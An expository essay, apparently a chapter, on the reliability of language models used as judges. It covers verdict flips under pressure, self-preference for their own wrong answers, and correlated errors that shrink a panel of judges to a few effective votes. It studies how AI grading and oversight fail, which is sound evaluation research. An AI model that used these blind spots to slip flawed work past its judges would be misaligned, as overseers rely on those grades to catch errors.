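*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often nine models changed their verdicts when used as judges. The nine included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all were older than the leading models of late 2026. The models graded prompts for safety, texts for toxicity or AI authorship, and political replies for hedging and refusal, so the results may not carry over to factual claims. The researchers repeated each question ten times, added random 64-character strings to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average across the three tests, verdicts changed in 2% of cases for Claude 4.6 Opus, the lowest rate, and 9% for Grok 4.1 Reasoning, the highest.

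Those rates are low even though the researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. But they set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero wherever a model allowed it. This suppresses much of the variation that re-asking is meant to detect. They also avoided paraphrases because a new wording can slightly change the meaning. Llama's answer about whether mammals lay eggs shows that this can happen with factual questions too.

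Asking "Are you sure?" is different because it puts pressure on the model. After a single challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. Claude 4.6 Opus, the most consistent model when nobody objected, changed 44% under sustained pressure. When another model argued against the verdict for ten turns and adapted its arguments, the models changed 62% to 91% of their verdicts.

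*Jagged Judges* reports that where correct labels existed, far more verdict changes moved away from the label than towards it. This is a good reason not to accept a retraction as a correction, but it doesn't show whether keeping a verdict is evidence that it is right. Suppose a judge starts with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 and changes 30% of its verdicts regardless of whether they are correct. It changes 24 correct verdicts and 6 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 62%. But it was equally likely to keep right and wrong verdicts, so keeping a verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the verdict is right. To find the ratio for a real judge, a developer needs to measure separately how often it keeps correct verdicts and how often it keeps wrong ones.

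Negation can be a severe test, and a developer can run it without labels by checking whether a probe gives a statement and its negation the same verdict. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained classified at least 81% of scientific statements correctly, but at most 41% of the negated versions. A probe that is right about a statement and wrong about its negation has given both the same verdict. Assuming that each negated sentence had its original in the test, this must have happened in at least 40% of pairs.

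Checking an answer's logical consequences tests more than repeating the question does, because it compares the answer with the model's other beliefs. Llama answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers can't all be true if the last one means every mammal, but the contradiction doesn't show which is wrong. A model that resolved it by changing the first answer to "platypuses are not mammals" would then pass the same check with two false beliefs instead of one.

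### Several copies of the same newspaper

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone trying to confirm a remembered train time by picturing the page of the timetable. He argues that the mental picture can't confirm the memory unless the picture's own accuracy can be tested. He compares the attempt to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

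Comparing copies of the same newspaper can reveal a smudge or misprint in one of them, but not a reporter's mistake, which appears in every copy. Asking a model the same question again works in much the same way. If the model never learned a composer's birthday, its guesses may spread over many dates, and asking again will probably expose the guessing, but if it learned a wrong date, it will repeat it. Gemma 2 9B confidently gave BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, and asking it five times would most likely have produced a clear majority for the same wrong answer.

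Agreement among a model's answers is evidence that it isn't guessing, which is useful because guesses are often wrong. But asking again adds little once guesses have been ruled out. If a false claim had an independent 60% chance of passing each round of re-asking and a true one had a 95% chance, passing five rounds would give a likelihood ratio of about 10, enough to raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 91%. If the 60% of false claims that pass are instead ones the model firmly believes, they will pass all five rounds, and the ratio will stay near 1.6 however many times the developer asks.

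If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but answers can be consistent and still be false. Neither better reasoning nor perfect coherence removes this limit. This is why Contrast-Consistent Search, a probe trained without labels, can't by itself identify which end of its scale means "true". Consistency is a sound test of whether a model has a belief at all, and the MASK benchmark uses it for that purpose.

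### Alarms without an answer key

Inconsistency can expose single errors, and enough of it proves that a set of verdicts falls short of a required accuracy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes a general method for this. Two judges grade the same items, and the developer sets a minimum accuracy. For every possible count of items per label in the answer key, a program checks whether both judges could have reached the minimum, given their verdicts. If no count allows it, at least one judge is below the minimum.

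A small case needs no program. Two judges mark ten claims as true or false and disagree on six. On each of those six, exactly one judge is right, which gives 6 correct verdicts between them. On the other four they can both be right, which adds at most 8. That makes at most 14 correct verdicts out of 20, and two judges with 80% accuracy would need 16. So they can't both be 80% accurate, whatever the truth about the ten claims. In general, if a₁ and a₂ are the judges' accuracies and d is the share of items on which they disagree:

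a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 − d

The alarm sounds when the judges disagree on more than 40% of the items if the minimum is 80%, or on more than 10% if the minimum is 95%.

The inequality also applies when one model grades the same claims twice. If a judge changes 9% of its yes-or-no verdicts the second time, its average accuracy over the two rounds can't exceed 95.5%. *Jagged Judges* reports 9% as its highest rate for simple repetition and reordering. If the judge changes 2%, the ceiling is 99%. A judge that was wrong about every claim both times would have a ceiling of 100%, because its verdicts never changed.

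The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault. In the ten-claim example, one judge could be right about all ten claims and the other about only four. If the two had agreed on all ten, the alarm would not have gone off, even if both were wrong every time. The absence of an alarm is therefore weaker evidence when the judges often make the same mistakes, and the method can't determine how often they do.

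Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration contains an error. GPT-4 and a panel of people had each compared 25 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, choosing answer A, answer B or a tie. The paper reports that no answer key would make both graders at least 50% accurate on all three labels, but at least one does. Both graders chose A for the same three pairs and a tie for another three. If those six verdicts are right and B is the correct choice for the other 19 pairs, both graders are perfect on A and on ties. On B, GPT-4 is right 10 times out of 19 and the panel 18 times, so the program should not have raised an alarm. The mistake doesn't affect the logic of the method, but anyone using the program should first test it on cases with a known answer.

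The method also assumes that every item has a correct answer. A developer who has an answer key can add it as a third judge. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that if the two models agree closely enough to avoid the alarm, but adding the key sets it off, logic alone is not enough to determine whether the key or the models are wrong.

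## Do judges favour their own mistakes?

A model that has learned that a composer was born on 14 May will accept that date when it acts as the judge, even if the date is wrong. Many researchers suspect that a judge also favours answers because it wrote them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other models or people. It is legitimate when the judge's output is better and harmful when it is worse.

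Suppose the composer was in fact born on 14 March. A judge sees two unsigned answers, its own ("She was born on 14 May") and another model's ("Her date of birth is 14 March"), and chooses its own. The vote doesn't reveal whether the judge went by the date or by the wording. In cases where the judge's own answer is right, there is also the innocent explanation that it chose the better answer. Researchers need a different comparison to isolate each explanation:

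| Why a judge might choose its own answer | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The answer is better | Use questions with known answers, and count separately the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong |
| The judge shares the false belief behind it | Have another model state the same wrong date, and count the votes that remain |
| The judge recognises the wording or finds it familiar | Have another model state the same wrong date, and count the votes that disappear |

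In most studies of self-preference, the judge must pick the better of two answers. In closed-book grading, it usually grades a single claim, so the percentages below don't apply directly.

### Recognition and familiarity

Early work focused on wording. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries and, separately, to pick out their own. GPT-4 was right about authorship 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

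The researchers also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name, although they hadn't written it. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2. The study is good evidence that models' recognition of their own summaries is correlated with their preference for them, but summaries have no answer key, so the study doesn't show how many of the preferences were mistakes.

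Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used people's votes as the standard. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They defined a judge's bias as:

bias = P(judge chooses its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge chooses the other answer | people prefer that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other, which gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. But this measure can't show that authorship caused the gap. A judge that favoured long answers, whoever wrote them, could produce a similar gap if GPT-4's answers were usually longer.

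Wataoka and colleagues suggested that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they would have been likely to write themselves. Most of the open models tested rated such text more highly than people did, to about the same degree whether or not the model had written it. On this account, a judge can favour its own style without recognising the style as its own. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias. Perplexity also can't be used to distinguish a judge's preference for familiar wording from its agreement with a factual claim, because a model tends to give lower perplexity to statements it believes.

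### Questions with known answers

To separate legitimate from harmful preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 factual questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and a set of programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair twice, in both orders, and could declare a tie. The researchers then took the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and computed two measures:

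legitimate share = votes for its own correct answer / all votes for its own answer

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answer / all pairs in which its own answer was wrong

The table gives results for five of the judges on the factual questions, averaged over the seven rivals.

| Judge | Chose the correct answer | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 61% | 48% |
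| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 76% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 84% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 89% | 73% |

The strongest judges have both a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate. This is possible because the legitimate share is a fraction of the judge's votes for itself, while the harmful rate is a fraction of the pairs in which its own answer is wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 80 pairs and wrong in 20, and it chooses its own answer in 76 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. Its legitimate share is 76 of its 91 votes for itself, or 84%, and its harmful rate is 15 of 20, or 75%.

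Harmful self-preference can only occur when the judge's own answer is wrong, so it is necessarily concentrated on questions the judge answers badly. However, on facts and mathematics, models that made fewer mistakes chose a larger share of their own wrong answers when judging. An overall accuracy of 80% is therefore weak evidence that a judge will find its own errors.

The harmful rate also depended heavily on the rival model. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer in 21% of pairs against GPT-4o and in every pair against Llama 3.2 1B, although it wasn't told which models it faced. Different questions for each rival may explain some of this gap. But a judge that only checked which answer matched its belief would have chosen its own every time. A well-argued correct answer can therefore probably overturn some false beliefs, though a judge that grades a single claim has no such answer to read.

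Chen and colleagues then let five judges reason before voting, and replaced them with versions trained to reason at length. These are the average harmful rates:

| | Facts | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 66% | 50% | 52% |
| Short reasoning | 54% | 29% | 32% |
| Model trained for long reasoning | 49% | 22% | 11% |

Reasoning helped judges least with facts, where there is often no calculation to recheck. The last row overstates the effect of reasoning length alone, because those judges are different models, each grading its own answers.

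### Another model's wrong answer as a control

A judge that flipped a coin would choose its own wrong answer half the time. The harmful rate would then be 50%, although a coin has no preference for anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this with a control. They took questions on which the judge was wrong and a rival was right, and looked for other models that had also been wrong. They then showed the judge the rival's correct answer again, this time next to another model's wrong answer instead of its own. For each question, the part of the preference due to authorship is:

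surplus = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery et al. and Chen et al., with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. They conclude that most reported self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

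The reductions behind that average vary widely. The average matches the mean of the reductions the paper lists for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. On MMLU, for instance, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 19% and those of other models 31%, which counts as a reduction of 167%. Such cases raise the average and partly obscure the judges that do favour themselves.

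More of the effect remained on factual questions than on mathematics. Seven of the 11 judges still showed a statistically significant surplus on MMLU, as did all three judges on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Judge and test | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Probability of choosing another model's wrong answer | Surplus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
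| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 28.5% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TruthfulQA | 28.9% | 16.6% | 12.3 |

"Uncertainty" is also too narrow a name for what the control removes, which includes confident false beliefs that the models share as well as guesswork. If another model's answer gives 14 May as the composer's birth date, a judge that is convinced of that date will choose that answer as readily as its own, and the control subtracts that vote too. Roytburg and colleagues point out that judges' votes were about equally uncertain whether they were judging their own answers or another model's, but a shared false belief would produce the same pattern.

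They also retested the benefit of reasoning and found it inconsistent. With reasoning, four of five judges gave their own wrong MMLU answers a higher probability than they did without it, but the surplus over the probability they gave other models' wrong answers fell for all five. Llama 3.3 70B's surplus dropped from 23 points to 10, while its probability of choosing its own wrong answer rose from 65% to 68%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used very different numbers of questions (58 and 591 for this judge), but it suggests that a judge can favour its own errors less without getting better at rejecting them.

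### Belief or wording

Roytburg and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of wording by repeating their test with only those other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Any remaining surplus must then come from how the models expressed or argued for that answer. Averaged over mathematics, code and facts, this surplus was 13 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8 for Qwen2.5 72B. It was zero or slightly negative for the other eight judges, so wording does not seem to matter for most of those tested.

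In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) gave judges a passage of about 4,200 words and had them compare two answers to a multiple-choice question about it. Each answer came with an explanation, and one of the answers was the judge's own. Replacing two words of the judge's own explanation with synonyms made judges a little better at rejecting their own wrong answers. For example, Mistral Small's accuracy on these cases rose from 27% to 34%, and Kimi K2's from 29% to 32%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered texts.

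The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the rival's correct answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once style no longer separates the two. In a third test, they swapped the explanations, pairing the correct option with the judge's explanation and the wrong option with the rival's. The three stronger models, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, then chose the correct option more often, so a familiar explanation sometimes outweighed their original belief.

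Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely, because that would require a judge's decisions to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. A closed-book judge has only its beliefs to go on, so it couldn't grade without them. A developer can still reasonably try to remove the influence of wording on the judge's decisions.

### Newer models

Studies of more recent models find self-preference too, though none combines factual claims, known answers and a control like that of Roytburg and colleagues. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its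 own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, which cancels out the answer's quality.

All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the small Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins would have given a different picture. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Revealing the authors' names reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard. (Labels can matter in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's can bias the verdict in either direction.)

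The doctors' review in Ansari and colleagues' study was unfinished, so the study doesn't establish which answers were wrong. Comparing judges on the same answer also doesn't rule out shared belief as the reason one judge favours it, because a judge that recommends a certain drug will naturally rate an answer recommending that drug higher than other judges do.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used a format closer to closed-book grading. Judges read one output and gave a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a given test. Automated checks had already established the right verdicts. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

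For code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For simple instructions, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. GPT-5's figure for code probably overstates its self-preference. It is good at programming, so its few failures are likely to be subtle, while weaker models' failures are easier to see. A fair control would compare failures that are equally hard to detect. On a test of medical advice, where a majority vote of models set the standard, self-preference was weaker for requirements about accuracy than for those about communication.

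Two other studies from 2026 bear on whether newer models notice their own errors, though neither compares those errors with another model's. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, models solved problems under invented laws of physics and then reviewed their work. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an error, the model reported that it had made none. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* recorded how confident models from six laboratories were in answers they had reached as agents. Under the original scoring, the models stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional rescoring, which counted fewer answers as wrong, reduced this share to about 50%.

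### Why the correction does not rescue closed-book grading

The re-analysis by Roytburg and colleagues might seem to clear judges of most of the charge. It does show that many of them are less partial to themselves than earlier studies implied. But a developer who grades claims needs to know how often the judge passes false ones, and that rate has two parts:

false claims of its own that it passes = comparable false claims by others that it passes + surplus due to authorship

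The correction for self-preference estimates how much more often a judge accepts its own wrong answers than another model's. It doesn't reduce the errors the judge would make whoever wrote the answer. A judge that passes every claim shows no self-preference and catches no errors. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B had a 62% chance of choosing its own wrong answer over the correct one, and a 43% chance of choosing another model's. Without any self-preference, it would still choose the wrong answer about 43% of the time, even though it was shown the correct one. A closed-book judge that sees only "She was born on 14 May" has no correct answer to compare the claim with.

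The grade is the same whether the judge passes this claim because it favours its own answers, because it believes the claim, or because it doesn't know the date and the claim sounds plausible. Ignorance is the most innocent of these reasons and, if Roytburg and colleagues are right, the most common. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, ignorance also left GPT-4o's verdicts close to chance on questions it had answered wrongly.

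The usual remedies for self-preference are therefore of limited help. Splitting an answer into atomic claims removes much of its original wording, and a developer can have another model rewrite the rest. Both steps should weaken any effect of recognition or familiarity. But the rewritten claim still gives the composer's birthday as 14 May, and a judge whose own knowledge contains the same error will still pass it.

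## Does a different model as judge solve the problem?

Using a different model as judge helps only with errors the two models don't share. If a model has learned the wrong birth date for a composer, a judge from another company may have learned the right one and will then reject the claim. But AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so if a popular website gives the wrong date, both models may have learned it.

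### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options.

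On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for models that choose among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline because people who write multiple-choice tests include wrong options that look right, and two models with nothing in common could both pick the same one. In closed-book grading, nobody writes wrong options to look right, but the policy's own errors are usually plausible too.

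The researchers also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less (5 points), while the same company added 7 and the same base architecture 8. Brand names can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

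Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a finer measure called CAPA. It has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer at random from its own output probabilities. For one question, that is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, then:

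c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (n − 1)

If two models each give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.8, they should agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65%, of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28. Unlike a measure that only compares which questions the models get wrong, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges had no reference answers, so this was closed-book grading. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains some of this, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B passed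 71% of answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. They did not identify the cause of this correlation.

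### How shared errors distort a score

A little arithmetic shows when a judge will overrate a policy and when it will underrate it. Suppose the judge is a hidden solver, which passes only answers that match its own. It then passes every answer where both models are right, and also those where both have made the same mistake:

judged accuracy = P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer)

The policy's true accuracy includes the cases where the policy is right and the judge is wrong:

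true accuracy = P(both right) + P(policy right, judge wrong)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the inflation of the score:

inflation = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(policy right, judge wrong)

The table gives one example with a policy weaker than its judge and one with a stronger policy. In both, the policy and judge give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, as on Helm.

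| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Policy's true accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Both right | 55% | 55% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 15% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9% | 9% |
| Policy right, judge wrong | 5% | 25% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Inflation (percentage points) | +4 | −16 |

When two models grade each other, both receive the same score even if one is much better. The score is only the rate at which they agree, and that rate is the same whichever model is the judge.

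Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge need not inflate a weaker policy's accuracy, though. If the 60% policy and the 80% judge made unrelated errors, both would be wrong on only 8% of questions, and the policy alone would be right on 12%. Even if they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both missed, the policy's judged accuracy would be about 53%, below its true 60%.

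The judged accuracy can also be correct even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If only a third of the weaker policy's shared errors matched, the judge would pass wrong answers to 5% of the questions and reject right answers to another 5%. These errors would cancel out, so the judged accuracy would be the correct 60%, but one verdict in ten would be wrong. Real judges also read the answer before grading it and tend to be too generous, so their scores may be higher than the formula predicts.

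### How many votes a panel is worth

If one judge shares some of the policy's errors, a developer could ask several judges and take a majority vote. This works well when the judges err independently. Suppose each judge's error on a claim counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, with variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average error of k judges then has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For n independent judges the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

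n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This tests reading, not recall of facts. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the total above about 2.6 votes.

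The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that the panel would have reached about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

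Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators disagreed on some items, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Newer models don't seem to have fixed the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two responses. The table compares this panel with others on the same 400 pairs.

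| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three most accurate judges also had the most similar errors. All three erred on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation among the six frontier models' errors stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for how hard the small models found each item, which suggests that difficult items alone don't explain the shared errors.

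Effective votes measure independence, not accuracy, so a panel with more of them can still be less accurate. The errors of a frontier model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding the five small models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective votes. But the mixed panel was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

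### Panels that grade facts

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested panels on closed-book grading. It took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number or replacing a name. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) graded the claims without consulting any sources. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a pass.

| What the false claims changed | Rule for passing a claim | True claims passed | False claims passed | Likelihood ratio |
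|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | At least two judges accept | 58% | 43% | 1.4 |
| A number | All three accept | 27% | 20% | 1.4 |
| A name | At least two judges accept | 64% | 12% | 5.4 |
| A name | All three accept | 39% | 3.5% | 11 |

For claims about numbers, a unanimous verdict was no better evidence than a majority verdict, and both were weak evidence. For claims about names, a unanimous verdict was somewhat better evidence. Judges tended to miss the same false claims, with a correlation of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names, close to Kohli's figure for a different task. When the same judges saw trusted references, they never unanimously accepted an altered claim that GPT-4o could detect.

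Larger judges did no better. Of 190 false scientific claims, the small panel unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B accepted 21. Developers often send a claim for a further check when judges disagree, but that wouldn't catch any of these claims, because the judges agreed on them.

A majority vote can even discard a correct answer when only a minority of the panel knows it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that 15 models reached 84.3% by majority vote on its questions, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best, so a vote may still be a sensible choice.

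*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the best case for using different models. Four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each answered questions without seeing the others' answers. When all four agreed on a problem from MATH-500, a mathematics test, they were right 99.5% of the time. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ, so models rarely agree on one by accident.

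Unanimous answers were less reliable on subjects that depend more on stored knowledge. When all four models agreed, they were right 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, all four gave the same wrong answer. Some of these matches come from the multiple-choice format, which offers few wrong answers. The majority answer was correct on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which is low for models of this class, so a set-up that let them perform better might also reduce the shared errors. Liu inspected the shared errors on GPQA and found that they came from a common convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

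Liu also measured how much using a different model helps. The correlation of errors was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula for effective votes, two answers from the same model count as 1.19 votes, and two from different families count as 1.36. A different model therefore helps, but its answer still adds much less than an independent vote would.

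### What kind of difference helps

Developers usually look for a judge from another model family. That didn't help in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), where judges compared claims with supplied evidence. A Qwen model and a Gemma model were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

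Even a judge of a different kind can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50% expected if the judges erred independently. The judges were grading essays, dialogues and similar texts against rubrics. On criteria with several levels, they agreed with each other more than with human raters, so part of the overlap may come from how they read the rubric rather than from mistakes about the text.

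In these studies, using models of different capability reduced shared errors more reliably than using models from different companies. Unfortunately, that usually means adding a less accurate judge.

Judges can also share an error even when they have the knowledge to avoid it. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade writing by 32 models. One text pitched investors on a company that would sell after-school tutoring in China. The judges gave it more than nine points out of ten and praised its formatting and projections, but none noticed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

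The researchers then had each judge write down what it knew about the subject before grading. The score Claude gave the pitch fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT's fell to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. Across the reported tests, this step reduced agreement between judges overall, although it raised agreement on educational and academic writing. The tasks have no answer key, so lower agreement doesn't prove that the new scores were better. But the scores for the pitch show that judges may agree because they all like its polish, and that asking them for the relevant facts first can break the agreement.

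Their study also found that the judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had a correlation of only 0.72. Averaging hides this disagreement, which matters to a developer who grades single claims and so depends on the individual verdicts.

### Can agreement reveal accuracy?

Under strict conditions, the accuracy of each of three judges can be estimated without an answer key. The judges' errors must be independent, and each judge must be equally accurate on true and false claims. By contrast, the no-knowledge alarm can only show that at least one judge is below a chosen standard.

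Suppose the judges' accuracies are a₁, a₂ and a₃. Two judges give the same yes-or-no verdict when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of claims on which judges 1 and 2 agree is:

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If x = 2a − 1 for each judge, this becomes much simpler:

2A₁₂ − 1 = x₁x₂

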